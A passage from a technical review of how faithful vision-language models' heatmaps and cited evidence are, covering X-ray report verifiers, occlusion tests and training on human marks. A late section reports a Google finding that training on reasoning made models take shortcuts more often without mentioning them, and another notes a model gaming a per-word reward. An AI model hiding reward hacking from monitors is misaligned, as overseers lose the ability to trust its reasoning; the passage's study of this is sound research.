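To train the verifier, Mahmood and colleagues took true findings from radiologists' reports and altered them. The largest of their datasets has 1.6 million real findings and 27 million fakes. One of their examples starts from an X-ray with edema:

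| Alteration | Finding | Box | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edema | 40% of the image | Real |
| Reversal | No edema | Empty | Fake |
| Relocation | Edema | 2% of the image, near one edge | Fake |
| Substitution | Lung cyst | 1% of the image, near the opposite edge | Fake |

One encoder represents the X-ray and another represents the finding. Training pulls the X-ray's representation towards those of its real findings and away from those of fake ones. A small network then takes both representations and produces the box and the verdict together.

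Relocated fakes cause a problem because the verifier doesn't receive the location. "Edema" with the right box and "edema" with a wrong box are the same input, but the first is labeled "real" and the second "fake". The original example has one real finding and two relocated copies, so a network trained only on those three would do best to give edema a one in three chance of being real. The reported accuracy suggests that training went better than this, but the description of the method doesn't explain how it avoids the conflict. Only the comparison of boxes in step 4 can reveal a misplaced finding.

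### How well the boxes and verdicts score

The table gives the results on four datasets, alongside those for the boxes drawn by MAIRA-2, a model that writes X-ray reports and locates the findings. The second column gives the share of fakes in each dataset.

| Dataset | Fakes | Verdict accuracy | Mean IoU of boxes | Mean IoU, MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome, clinician-checked part | 85% | 92% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
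| MS-CXR | 92% | 94% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 87% | 92% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| VinDr-CXR | 73% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.42 |

If the test portions contain the same mix as the full datasets, a program that called every finding fake would be right 92% of the time on MS-CXR, about two points below the verifier's accuracy. The verifier's result on VinDr-CXR is more impressive, because the same program would be right only 73% of the time there.

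The boxes also mean different things in different datasets. *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning* (Wu, Agu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset that programs built from 242,072 X-rays and their reports. Its boxes outline anatomical regions rather than individual findings, so if a report mentions an opacity in the right lung, the box surrounds the whole right lung. The table uses only a sample of 500 patients, for whom clinicians validated and corrected the automatic annotations. The verifier's IoU of 0.54 on this sample shows that it can roughly locate the right part of the body. In MS-CXR and VinDr-CXR, radiologists drew boxes around the findings, so the scores on those two datasets are closer to a comparison with decisive evidence.

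Chests also appear in much the same place on every X-ray. A program that drew the same average box for every case of edema might therefore score fairly well without analysing the image, like the program that always highlights the centre of a photograph. Mahmood and colleagues did not include such a program in their comparisons.

One comparison by Mahmood and colleagues suggests that accurate verdicts don't depend on accurate boxes. When they used a generic pretrained encoder instead of training the whole system together, the IoU on ChestX-ray8 fell from 0.57 to 0.42, but verdict accuracy stayed at 92%. On the other three datasets, the IoU fell by 0.12 to 0.16 and accuracy by 1 to 5 points. HAMMER, the system for altered news photographs, also kept its accuracy when its boxes became useless. The box and the verdict are more closely connected in the X-ray verifier because the same small network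 produces both, but the verdict still isn't calculated from the box. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test whether covering the boxed region changes the verdict, so their results are only about plausibility.

### From single findings to a score for the report

The system also gives each report an error score, adapted from a quality score that Mahmood, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Automated Radiology Report Quality through Fine-Grained Phrasal Grounding of Clinical Findings*, had proposed. It combines the verdicts with the overlap between the verifier's boxes and the indicated locations:

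error = 1 − ½ × (share of findings judged real + ½ × average IoU)

If the verifier accepts three of four findings and the average IoU is 0.60, the error is 1 − ½ × (0.75 + 0.30) = 0.475. Because the formula halves the overlap, even a perfect report gets 0.25. (The printed formula divides the number of findings judged real by itself, which would keep every error between 0.25 and 0.50. Some of the reported errors are above 0.70, so Mahmood and colleagues presumably used the share of all findings, as here.)

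Mahmood and colleagues calculated this error for the reports of seven generators on four datasets, once with the verifier's output and once with the correct findings and locations. The two sets of errors had a concordance correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the numbers are identical. They conclude that a hospital without the correct answers could use the verifier's output instead.

But the 0.997 seems to describe averages. Calculating the coefficient from the 28 published pairs of averages, one for each generator on each dataset, gives the same value. Averages can hide mistakes on individual findings, because if the verifier accepts one false finding and rejects one true one, the share of findings judged real doesn't change. Some of the agreement also comes from differences between the datasets, since errors were much higher on two of them. Within ChestX-ray8 alone, the coefficient is about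 0.97, which is still high, and the verifier looks useful for comparing report generators. For a doctor checking a particular sentence in one draft, the accuracy on single findings is the better guide.

In the reviews published by the conference, one reviewer of Mahmood and colleagues' paper pointed out that the verifier was trained only on planted errors, which may differ from the mistakes that report generators make. The reviewer added that no radiologist had judged whether the flagged errors matter clinically, and that the score treats all errors as equally serious. The verifier also can't detect findings that a report leaves out.

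*Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system. Its accuracy and IoU figures are identical to the later paper's, so they aren't independent confirmation. The paper also tests a way to correct the reports. A program deletes the words of each rejected finding, and the language model Llama 3.2 turns what is left into a proper sentence. The corrected reports scored an average of about 40% better on three measures of similarity to the radiologists' reports.

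A higher similarity score doesn't guarantee a safe correction. One draft report ruled out several conditions, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The verifier rejected "no pneumothorax", implying that there was one. Llama then rewrote the sentence to rule out "other significant abnormalities", so the corrected report still ruled out a collapsed lung.

### Attention inside and outside the radiologist's box

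VLMs that answer questions about X-rays usually don't output boxes, so developers show an attention heatmap or another saliency map instead. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether such maps match radiologists' marks and whether they show what affected the answer. Each question was about whether a particular finding was present.

They mainly tested MedGemma-4B, a medical VLM from Google, in its original form and in two versions with extra training to make their answers more consistent when a question is reworded. One version had this training in only five of the model's layers, and the other had it in all 34. For comparison, they tested LLaVA-RAD, which specialises in X-rays, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. They used two conventional image classifiers trained on chest X-rays as controls, to check that the tests could identify a good map.

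The first test used 637 cases from the PadChest dataset with radiologists' boxes. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the attention over layers 10 to 20, kept the top 10% of patches and measured how much of it fell inside the box. As a control, they repeated the measurement with the box in the wrong place or at the wrong size. These are the results for the original MedGemma:

| Box | Attention inside |
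|---|---|
| Radiologist's box | 0.037 |
| Shifted box | 0.042 |
| Box of random size | 0.048 |
| Box placed at random, far away | 0.052 |

The radiologist's box ranked last. Its difference from the shifted box could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the radiologist's box runs from 0.031 to 0.044. This is good evidence that attention doesn't favour the finding, but only weak evidence that attention avoids it. The same pattern appeared in the other two versions of MedGemma and in nine groups of layers.

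A shifted control box may still cover part of the finding, which would make even a good heatmap look no better than chance. A distant box avoids this, but it may land on a shoulder or an empty corner, which a model could ignore without having learned anything about the disease. Using both controls helps, and here neither comparison favoured the heatmap.

The same choice arises when researchers hide regions instead of measuring attention. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* mirrors the radiologist's box across the middle of the chest, so a box on the left lung moves to the same place on the right. If the mirrored box overlaps the original, the researchers shift the box along the same side. For 11 of the 452 boxes, which were very large, the researchers had to use a corner. Mirroring works poorly for diseases that affect both lungs, because the control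 then hides evidence too. In 176 cases, the radiologist had drawn more than one box for the same finding and the other boxes stayed visible, so hiding one may change nothing, as with the shop sign and the number plates.

### Masks and the classifier controls

In the second test, Sadanandan and Behzadan used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality pixel by pixel. They compared four ways of making a heatmap from a VLM, and none put more than 22% of its saliency inside the outline. By contrast, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps scored better against the correct outlines than against shuffled ones on every measure, so they conclude that the problem is the VLMs' heatmaps and not the test.

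The scores don't support such a sharp contrast. In this table, the classifier column is for one of the two classifiers, and each figure for MedGemma comes from a version and heatmap method that did well on that measure:

| Measure | Classifier | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point falls inside the outline | 37.5% | 44% to 51% |
| Gain over shuffled outlines, in percentage points | 12.5 | 17.1 |
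| Share of saliency inside the outline | 0.209 | 0.214 |
| Gain in average precision over shuffled outlines | 0.074 | 0.107 |

The 22% limit therefore applies to this classifier too. Its average precision was higher than that of one of MedGemma's maps (0.306 against 0.279), but its gain over shuffled outlines was smaller. For the fully retrained MedGemma, gradient-weighted attention beat the shuffled control on at least one measure for eight of the ten abnormalities. The other two had only eight samples and one sample.

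Some of MedGemma's heatmaps agreed with radiologists better than chance on CheXlocalize, but its attention did not on PadChest. Other methods and models did much worse. For MedGemma, attention rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers, put its highest point inside the radiologists' outline 0.3% of the time. Qwen3-VL's attention never put its highest point there.

### Hiding the X-ray one patch at a time

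The third test used occlusion. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest X-ray into 256 patches, greyed them out one at a time, and measured each patch's importance by the drop in the answer margin, which is how strongly the model favors its answer. A patch's importance is negative if hiding it increases the margin. They compared the resulting causal map of 256 values with the attention map by rank correlation. For Qwen3-VL, they used 64 larger patches to save memory.

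| Model | Correlation of attention with causal importance | Causal importance inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers retrained | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

(The attention figures are higher than in the box test, probably because they no longer count only the top 10% of patches.)

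For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, patches that received more attention mattered slightly less to the answer. All four confidence intervals are below zero, so the direction is unlikely to be chance on this dataset. But the correlations are small. Even at −0.168, attention rank accounts for less than 3% of the variation in importance rank, so the two are better described as almost unrelated than as opposites.

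The last two columns show that someone who saw only MedGemma's heatmap would underestimate how much the model relied on the radiologist's box, which contained 15% to 18% of the causal importance but only about 9% of the attention. Qwen3-VL shows the reverse, with 20% of its attention inside the box but only 3% of the causal importance. Its heatmap would look the most reassuring of the five to a radiologist, although the coarser grid may account for part of the difference.

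A later version of the model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, also used the marked regions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, hiding the radiologist's box changed its correct answers more often than hiding a distant corner did, by 27.9 percentage points. For enlarged hearts, hiding the box changed 35.1% of its correct answers, compared with 3.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The researchers' reference classifier changed only 1.0% of its correct answers even though the image is its only input, so a small change doesn't prove that a model ignores the image.

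### Why LLaVA-RAD has the best correlation

LLaVA-RAD is the only model in the table whose attention rises with causal importance. It would rank first by this measure, but it hardly uses the X-ray. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time.

Rank correlation doesn't show this because it compares only the order of the patches, so attention can agree with that order even when no patch could change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan also take the 0.005 in the table as a sign that the model barely uses the image. If that figure is a share of the total, like the attention figure next to it, it shows where the effects were, not how large they were. The 99.1% is better evidence of how little the model uses the image. A faithfulness score for a heatmap should therefore come with a test of whether removing the whole image changes the answer.

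Ignoring the image can make a model look reliable. *PSF-Med* describes a trade-off between answering consistently and using the image. MedGemma-27B rarely changes its answer when someone rewords the question, but it also tends to give the same answer without the X-ray. The smaller MedGemma-4B depends more on the X-ray and changes its answers more often.

### Does the negative result hold?

The negative correlations did not appear on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, where the correlation across 300 questions about X-rays was +0.061 for two versions of MedGemma and +0.053 for the third. Sadanandan and Behzadan treat this as a replication because attention still fails to track causal importance, and they regard the changing sign as another reason not to rely on heatmaps. That reading seems fair for the claim that attention is a poor guide, but the positive correlations rule out the stronger claim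 that attention generally points away from the cause. Agreement with the radiologists was also poor, with more attention in the correct box than in shuffled ones in only 27% to 33% of cases.

The results also depend on how changes are counted. When Sadanandan and Behzadan counted a change in either direction as important, the PadChest correlations for MedGemma's attention ranged from −0.20 to −0.26. Integrated gradients, which has a better theoretical justification than attention, did no better, at −0.21 to −0.28. RISE had a correlation of about 0.01 because the models hardly responded to its random masks. This weak response casts some doubt on the causal maps too, because if hiding one patch in 256 has a tiny effect, the ranking of patches may be mostly noise. However, noise would pull the correlations towards zero and wouldn't make them consistently negative.

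A larger gap is that the study reports no patch-occlusion correlations for the two classifiers, although according to one caption they pass all three kinds of test. The study therefore has no example of a good heatmap passing the test that the VLMs failed. The classifiers' Grad-CAM maps might also have had correlations near zero, in which case the VLMs' failure would be partly due to the method of hiding single patches. The study did run the insertion test on DenseNet, one of the classifiers, but DenseNet beat a random order by only 0.024. The VLMs differed from a random order by at most 0.024 in either direction, so this test doesn't clearly separate them from DenseNet.

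Consistent with the main result, Wen and colleagues found negative correlations when they removed whole objects from everyday scenes, using a different method and a smaller Qwen model. Given both studies, it is unwise to treat a VLM's attention map as a record of what determined its answer. The claim that classifiers' heatmaps are faithful on X-rays has much weaker support.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model whose attention they couldn't extract. They hid the radiologist's box, then a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, greying out the box reduced the answer margin by 0.568 more than greying out the random region. When they blurred the regions instead, the difference was 0.692. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, which could be chance. They suggest that CheXagent relies on the marked evidence only where the annotation style matches its training.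 The datasets may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the findings. Either way, a model that uses the right evidence on one hospital's X-rays may not do so on another's.

### Training a model to point, asking it to, or doing neither

The report verifier's boxes overlap the correct ones with an IoU of around 0.5, while MedGemma's attention on PadChest does no better than a misplaced box. This difference is mostly due to training. Mahmood and colleagues penalised the verifier for every misplaced box, whereas MedGemma's ordinary training doesn't reward attention to the regions a radiologist would mark. The comparison doesn't show that the verifier bases its verdicts on better evidence, because nobody has tested whether those verdicts change when the evidence is hidden, and MedGemma's answers depended on the marked regions more than its attention suggested.

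A developer can also ask a VLM where the finding is. *Beyond Diagnosis* did this with CheXlocalize by laying a grid over each X-ray and asking for coordinates. GPT-5 located 49.7% of the abnormalities correctly, GPT-4 39.1% and MedGemma 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a specialised network and 80.1% for radiologists. Some of MedGemma's heatmaps peaked inside the radiologists' outline more often than its coordinates were correct, though the two studies scored different sets of abnormalities. A model may process the right region without being able to give its coordinates.

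*XBench* (2025) compared, on 36 findings, seven models that match images with text. The models that recognised findings better often produced heatmaps that located them better too. This is a reason to expect heatmaps to agree more with radiologists as recognition improves, but the benchmark measures overlap, not causal importance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan leave open whether models with a built-in pointing output would do better than the ones they tested. The missing experiment is to run both kinds of test on one model. A researcher could hide the box that the report verifier predicts, then hide a control region of the same size, and each time record the model's probability that the finding is real. If hiding the box changed that probability much more than hiding the control region, that would be direct evidence that a model trained to point can also use the right evidence.

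### From X-rays to news photographs

None of these studies tested news photographs, and their scores probably wouldn't carry over to them. The heart is in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a verifier can learn where to draw a box without analysing the particular image, whereas a shop sign can be anywhere in a news photograph or absent. Most of the X-ray statements also concern something visible, such as fluid in a lung, while the decisive evidence against many false captions is outside the photograph.

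The weak results may not hold for other kinds of images either. Qwen3-VL is a general model, and its poor agreement with radiologists may be due to its limited knowledge of X-rays. Its attention could be more informative on street scenes, though Wen and colleagues' results for a smaller version are not encouraging.

The controls would need adjusting. A box shifted off the Italian sign would usually land on bare wall, which almost any verifier would ignore, and the mirrored position has no special meaning in a street scene. Another sign in the same photograph, similar in size but without readable words, would be a harder test.

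## Training models to highlight what people highlight

When a model's heatmap misses the evidence that people marked, a developer can train the model until the heatmap matches the marks. Ideally, the verifier for the flooded street then bases its verdict on the shop sign instead of the dark sky, and its heatmap moves to the sign as a result. But the heatmap could also move to the sign while the verdict still depends on the sky, and the overlap with the human marks would be the same. Trained box outputs such as HAMMER's can fail this way because separate parts of the network produce the box and the verdict. Some newer methods tie the highlight more closely to the verdict, which should make it harder to change one without the other.

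### Turning overlap into a reward

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, trained two small VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on how well their saliency maps matched boxes drawn by people. The models reason in writing before they answer. For each word they write, the contribution of an image patch is

contribution = sum over all layers and attention heads of (attention weight × effect of the patch's content on the word's score)

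with negative contributions set to zero. This avoids one weakness of plain attention, which can give a large weight to a patch that contributes little. The model computes most of these quantities anyway, so the map is cheap. It leaves out any information that a patch passes on through other positions, however, and Gong and colleagues accept that gradient or perturbation methods may be more faithful. Those methods would be too slow to run on every answer during training.

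The method then traces the image's influence through the written reasoning to the answer. If the word "Italian" in the reasoning has a weight of 0.3 on the shop sign, and the answer "refuted" has a weight of 0.5 on "Italian", the sign gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 by this route. The method adds up these products over all the reasoning words and uses the total as the attention weight in the formula above. It then sums the maps for all the answer words to get the final map. The score of this map is the share of its saliency that falls inside the human box.

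The reward for a response is

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 1 if the format is correct + share of saliency inside the box

For each question, the model writes eight responses, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight are correct and properly formatted, their rewards differ only because of the map. Gong and colleagues first trained the models on 272,881 worked examples of reasoning, then applied the reward to 8,080 questions with boxes.

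These results are for the 7B model. The last column averages nine of the paper's ten benchmarks, leaving out one that uses a different scale.

| Version | Saliency inside the box | Highest point inside the box | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% | 65.1 |
| After the worked examples | 23.7% | 29.0% | 66.0 |
| Then rewarded for answers and format | 25.3% | 32.6% | 67.1 |
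| Then rewarded for answers, format and map | 30.1% | 38.6% | 68.6 |

The last two rows are alternatives, and comparing them isolates the effect of the map reward. The reward accounts for less than half of the total improvement in overlap. It also adds 1.5 points to the average benchmark score, but more than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, SalBench, where the task is to spot the odd one out among similar shapes. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks is about 0.8 points.

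### Did the reliance change, or only the map?

Gong and colleagues call a reasoning process faithful when its saliency map agrees with the human boxes. In this report's terms, that agreement is plausibility, and the rise from 19.3% to 30.1% could occur without any change in what determines the answers.

This could happen, for example, because the score is a share of the counted saliency, and the map counts only influence that passes through the written reasoning. A verifier could write that the sign is in Italian, which would put most of the counted saliency on the sign, but still base its verdict directly on the sky. The map leaves out that direct influence, so it would not lower the score.

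The deletion and insertion tests don't settle the matter either. Gong and colleagues scored the probability the model still gave its original output, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full one. On a set of captioned photographs, removing the top 5% of pixels lowered the score to 71.0 with their maps and to 76.4 with the next best method. Restoring 30% of the pixels to a blank image raised it to 45.2 with their maps and 45.7 with the best method. The maps compare well with the alternatives, but these tests used the 3B model before any of the training, and rewarding a model for its maps could make them a worse guide to it.

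A test with noise comes closer. Gong and colleagues added noise to either the foreground of the test images, presumably the boxed region, or the background. The columns of their published results seem to be in the wrong order, because as labelled, heavier noise makes both models more accurate. Swapping the two middle noise columns fixes this. Accuracy without noise was 70.8% for the original 7B model and 74.4% for the trained one, and it then fell by these amounts:

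| Noise | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, foreground | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Moderate, background | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Heavy, foreground | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Heavy, background | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the foreground was noisy, which suggests that it relied more on the evidence people had boxed. Gong and colleagues also report that it lost less than the original when the background was noisy, but in percentage points it lost as much or slightly more. The training therefore seems to have increased the model's reliance on the foreground without reducing its reliance on the background. In the flooded street example, the sign would have more influence on the verifier's output, but the sky would still affect it.

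The noise test also compares the trained model only with the original. The version trained without the map reward also had better overlap than the original, so it might have shown the same extra sensitivity to foreground noise.

Another result does suggest that the map reward affected the model's answers as well as its map. Gong and colleagues trained one version on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers. Its average benchmark score was 68.0, compared with 66.0 before reinforcement learning and 67.1 for the version rewarded for answers and format. The improvement might not come from better use of the boxed evidence, because the reward also favours whatever kind of written reasoning produces a concentrated map, and the trained model's reasoning was noticeably shorter and less repetitive.

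The model probably came to rely somewhat more on the boxed regions, but the evidence doesn't show how much of that change came from rewarding the map.

### Choosing the evidence before the verdict

Another way to tie the highlight to the verdict is to let the model see only what it highlights. Nguyen, Rudra and Nejdl (2026), in *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media*, did this for tweets with photographs from seven natural disasters. Their system sorts each tweet into one of five classes, such as infrastructure damage or rescue effort:

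1. A network reads the whole tweet and its photograph, and marks each word as selected or not.
2. It compares the selected words with the image patches and scores each patch by its closest match.
3. The system replaces every unselected word with an asterisk and blurs the patches with low scores.
4. A second network classifies the tweet from what remains.

Three annotators who knew each tweet's class marked the words that explained it, to provide training data for the word selector. Their agreement had a Fleiss' κ of 0.71, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Nobody marked the photographs, because Nguyen and colleagues considered drawing boxes on them costly and ill-defined. If the annotators marked "whole wall collapsed", the image highlight is the region the network matches most closely to those words.

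The words the system selected matched the human marks with an F1 of 0.826. People who saw only the selected image patches classified 20 tweets with 74% accuracy, compared with 62% when they saw highlights that RISE produced for an ordinary image classifier. The system's own classifications had an average F1 of 0.822 across the five classes. The best comparison system scored 0.834 but gave no explanation.

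This way of finding image evidence depends on the words and the picture agreeing. Two VLMs rated how well they matched in the disaster tweets, with average scores of 4.1 and 3.8 out of 5. A false caption, however, may conflict with the picture. In the flooded street example, the decisive words are "in Porto", and the decisive patch is a sign that contradicts them. A method that looks for the patch most similar to the selected words would more likely highlight the water, since it matches "flooding".

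When Nguyen and colleagues removed the selected words and patches, performance fell by 0.514 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report this as a drop of 51%, but it is 51 percentage points. Keeping only the selection lowered performance by 0.072, so the selection contains most of what the classifier needs. The size of the larger drop is harder to interpret, because the classifier had been trained only on selected evidence and they did not test removing other words and patches for comparison.

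Selecting first guarantees that the second network never receives the unselected words. The guarantee is weaker for the photograph because the unselected patches are only blurred, so the network still receives some information from them, such as the darkness of a sky.

As with other select-then-predict systems, the selector reads everything, so the selected evidence may not be the reason for the class. Here the selector even trains on the sum

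selector loss = class loss + 0.09 × word loss

so it learns to predict the class as well as the human marks. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector trained to imitate human marks could make its decision from "Iran" and pass on "disappointed", which looks perfectly sensible as a highlight.

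Jacovi and Goldberg found that punctuation may also carry a hidden signal, in addition to the one in the positions of the selected words. A classifier given little more than counts of punctuation marks and capital letters correctly guessed 58% of one system's verdicts on film reviews when the counts came from the selected words, and 51% when they came from the full review.

Their alternative reverses the order. The model first reaches a verdict from the full text, a separate step selects evidence for that verdict, and the model then has to reach the same verdict from the selection alone. The highlight is presented as enough evidence for the verdict, rather than as the only thing the model considered. This is a more modest claim, and a user can check it.

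### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

*Evidence-RL* (2026) drops the saliency map and rewards a model for giving answers that become less likely when the evidence is missing. It doesn't need people to mark the evidence for each question, but it uses the boxes around objects in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, as rough guesses about where the evidence might be.

The method does not edit the photograph itself. It replaces the model's internal representation of each patch in the box with the average of neighbouring patches, which removes the content of the region without creating a grey rectangle. For each answer, it measures

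drop = log probability of the answer with the full image − log probability with the region replaced

It repeats this for three control regions of the same size elsewhere in the picture, and compares the results:

margin = tanh((drop for the evidence − average drop for the controls) / standard deviation of the control drops)

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The reward is then

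reward = correctness × ½ × (1 + tanh(margin / 0.20)) + 0.10 × margin

A correct answer gets about half the full reward when the evidence matters no more than the controls, and nearly all of it when the evidence clearly matters more. A wrong answer gets very little in either case.

Here are invented drops for two flooded-street verifiers that both correctly answer "refuted":

| Region replaced | Verifier that uses the sign | Verifier that uses the sky |
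|---|---|---|
| Shop sign | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| Patch of sky | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Patch of water | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Patch of wall | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Margin | 1.00 | −0.63 |

The first verifier earns the full reward and the second almost nothing, even though a heatmap could highlight the sign for both.

In one of the paper's examples, a picture shows a car with one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. Two responses gave the correct total of four, one by assuming that a car has two wheels at each end and the other by counting the wheels in the picture. A reward based only on correct answers would score them equally, but the paper's reward gave 0.11 to the first and 0.78 to the second.

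Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. The other three models gained between 1.3 and 11.3 points. For the newest of them, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers also trained a second copy on the same data with a reward for correctness only, a control that the noise test in *Saliency-R1* lacked. The control averaged 61.2, against 73.8 with the evidence reward. This gap of 12.6 points overstates the benefit somewhat, because the control got worse during training. Its score on one benchmark fell from 66.2 to 36.0, and without that benchmark the gap is about 9 points.

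Most of these benchmarks measure correct answers, which are only indirect evidence of reliance. FREAK is more informative because its pictures contradict a model's prior knowledge, such as a rickshaw with three tyres or glasses with one arm. Scores on it rose from 12.2 to 26.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 10.0 to 23.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. Both are still low, but a model that answered from prior knowledge would keep getting these questions wrong. In another case, a question about the mass of a cement truck came with a blank picture. The original model correctly chose 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. That counted as an error, but a verifier should probably give the same reply when a photograph contains nothing relevant to the claim.

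The reward has weaknesses too. The margin measures whether the evidence stands out from the controls, not how much the evidence affects the answer. If replacing the sign lowers the log probability by 0.010 and replacing the controls lowers it by 0.001 to 0.003, the margin is still close to 1, although the answer barely depends on any of them. The boxes are also rough. Before training, replacing the object in the box mattered more than replacing the controls in only 63% of counting questions, where chance is 50%.

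A bigger problem for fact-checking is that the reward works poorly when there are only two possible answers. In this kind of training, the model learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question. All the responses earned the same reward in 79% of cases when the question was whether an object was present, compared with 24% for counting. A verifier that answers "supported" or "refuted" would probably be hard to train for the same reason.

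The researchers also tried scoring the written reasoning instead of the final answer, by averaging the margin over every word. Although the margin measures causal importance, the model could raise the average without using the evidence more, because it controlled which words were included. It cut connecting words, which had low margins, until its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens (words or parts of words). This version earned higher rewards in training but gained slightly less on the benchmarks, 10.6 points against 11.3.

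### Accuracy against plausibility in earlier text classifiers

Both of these image methods raised accuracy. In earlier work on text, researchers expected training on human marks to lower accuracy, because a model made to use the words people chose may have to give up other words that help it predict. Resck and colleagues measured this trade-off in hate speech detection and in sentiment analysis of film reviews and tweets. Their models, now very dated, were two small transformers and a logistic regression based on word frequencies.

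They trained each model on

total loss = w × ordinary loss + (1 − w) × rationale loss

where the rationale loss is low if the model reaches the right class from the human-marked words alone and not from random words in the same text. Varying w gave a series of models, from one trained only for accuracy to others that put more weight on the human marks. Resck and colleagues explained each model's predictions with LIME and measured agreement with the marks by AUPRC.

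For DistilBERT, one of the transformers, agreement on hate speech rose by 1.1 points and accuracy fell by 0.8. About half of the explanations already matched the human marks perfectly, and among the rest agreement rose by 3.3 points. The logistic regression lost far more accuracy on the same task, 9.4 points, for a gain of 7.0 in agreement. Agreement rose in all nine combinations of model and task, while accuracy rose slightly in five and fell in four. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Resck and colleagues used the test results to pick the best compromise between agreement and accuracy for each combination.

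So the trade-off was real in some cases but usually small. Faithfulness also changed. With DistilBERT on hate speech, the highlighted words became much more sufficient for the verdict and slightly less comprehensive. The gain in sufficiency may partly reflect practice, since Carton and colleagues had already found that models often do better on fragments after training on them.

### Does aiming for plausibility reward persuasion?

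Jacovi and Goldberg object to the whole aim. As Resck and colleagues summarise the argument, designing an explanation method to be plausible means trying to convince the user that the decision was right, possibly with an unfaithful justification. They regard this as an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

The flooded street example shows why the objection has force. Before training, the heatmap highlights the sky, so anyone who looks at it can see that something is wrong. If training moves the highlight to the sign but the verdict still depends on the sky, the fault remains and users can no longer see it. They would also prefer the new heatmap. In a small study by Gong and colleagues, 12 volunteers rated the quality of ten saliency maps, giving an average of 3.6 out of 5 for the original model and 4.5 for the trained one. The ratings would be just as high if training had improved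 only the map and not the basis for the verdict.

Google reported a similar effect in written reasoning in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts taken without being mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had stopped making the reasoning visible, shortcuts were mentioned about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

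Heatmaps differ from written reasoning, but training either one acts on the visible account of a decision, which can change more easily than the decision itself. Google's developers could still detect the shortcuts in the solutions, whereas a fact-checker usually has only the verdict and the highlight to go on.

Resck and colleagues reply that their method never trains the explanation. LIME plays no part in the training, so the model can't learn to manipulate it, and any change in the highlights should come from a change in the model. They add that their method might also correct a model's reliance on shortcuts. This is reasonable to hope for, because human marks contain information that the labels lack. If dark skies and false captions always occur together in the training data, the labels alone can't train a verifier to use the sign instead of the sky, but a box around the sign can. However,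 they did not demonstrate this. They trained mainly the final layer of their language models and expect that removing shortcuts would require changing most of the network, which they leave to future work.

Their reply also doesn't cover *Saliency-R1*, which puts the map itself into the reward. The reply fits *Evidence-RL* better, where a model earns the full reward only if its answer becomes less likely when the evidence is removed. The objection therefore seems strongest against training that rewards only the highlight, and much weaker against training that rewards dependence on the evidence. Even then, the marks have to be good, because a reward based on one annotator's box around the sign would discourage a verifier from using the number plates, which are equally good evidence.

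The worst outcome of training on human marks is a model that highlights the evidence people marked but still bases its verdict on something else. A developer can check for this with a causal test kept out of the training. For the flooded street, the developer could replace the dark sky with a clear one and record how the probability of "refuted" changes, both before and after training. A second verifier trained on the same photographs without the marks would show whether the marks made the difference. If the highlight has moved to the sign but a clear sky still changes the verdict, the developer would be better off with the old heatmap, because it showed that the model relied on the sky.

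## When the model states which evidence it used

The simplest way to get a highlight from a VLM is to ask for one. A prompt can tell the model to name the relevant panel of a figure, quote the decisive words or give the coordinates of a box. This also works with commercial models whose attention weights and gradients are hidden. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *CiteVQA* that users in law, finance and medicine need to trace each conclusion to a particular place in a document.

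But a model generates this statement the same way it generates the answer, and the statement may not describe how the model reached that answer. A verifier trained on human explanations could cite the Italian shop sign because a person would, even if the dark sky determined the verdict. The statement therefore needs the same two tests as a saliency map. One compares it with the evidence people marked, and the other changes the cited evidence to see whether the answer changes.

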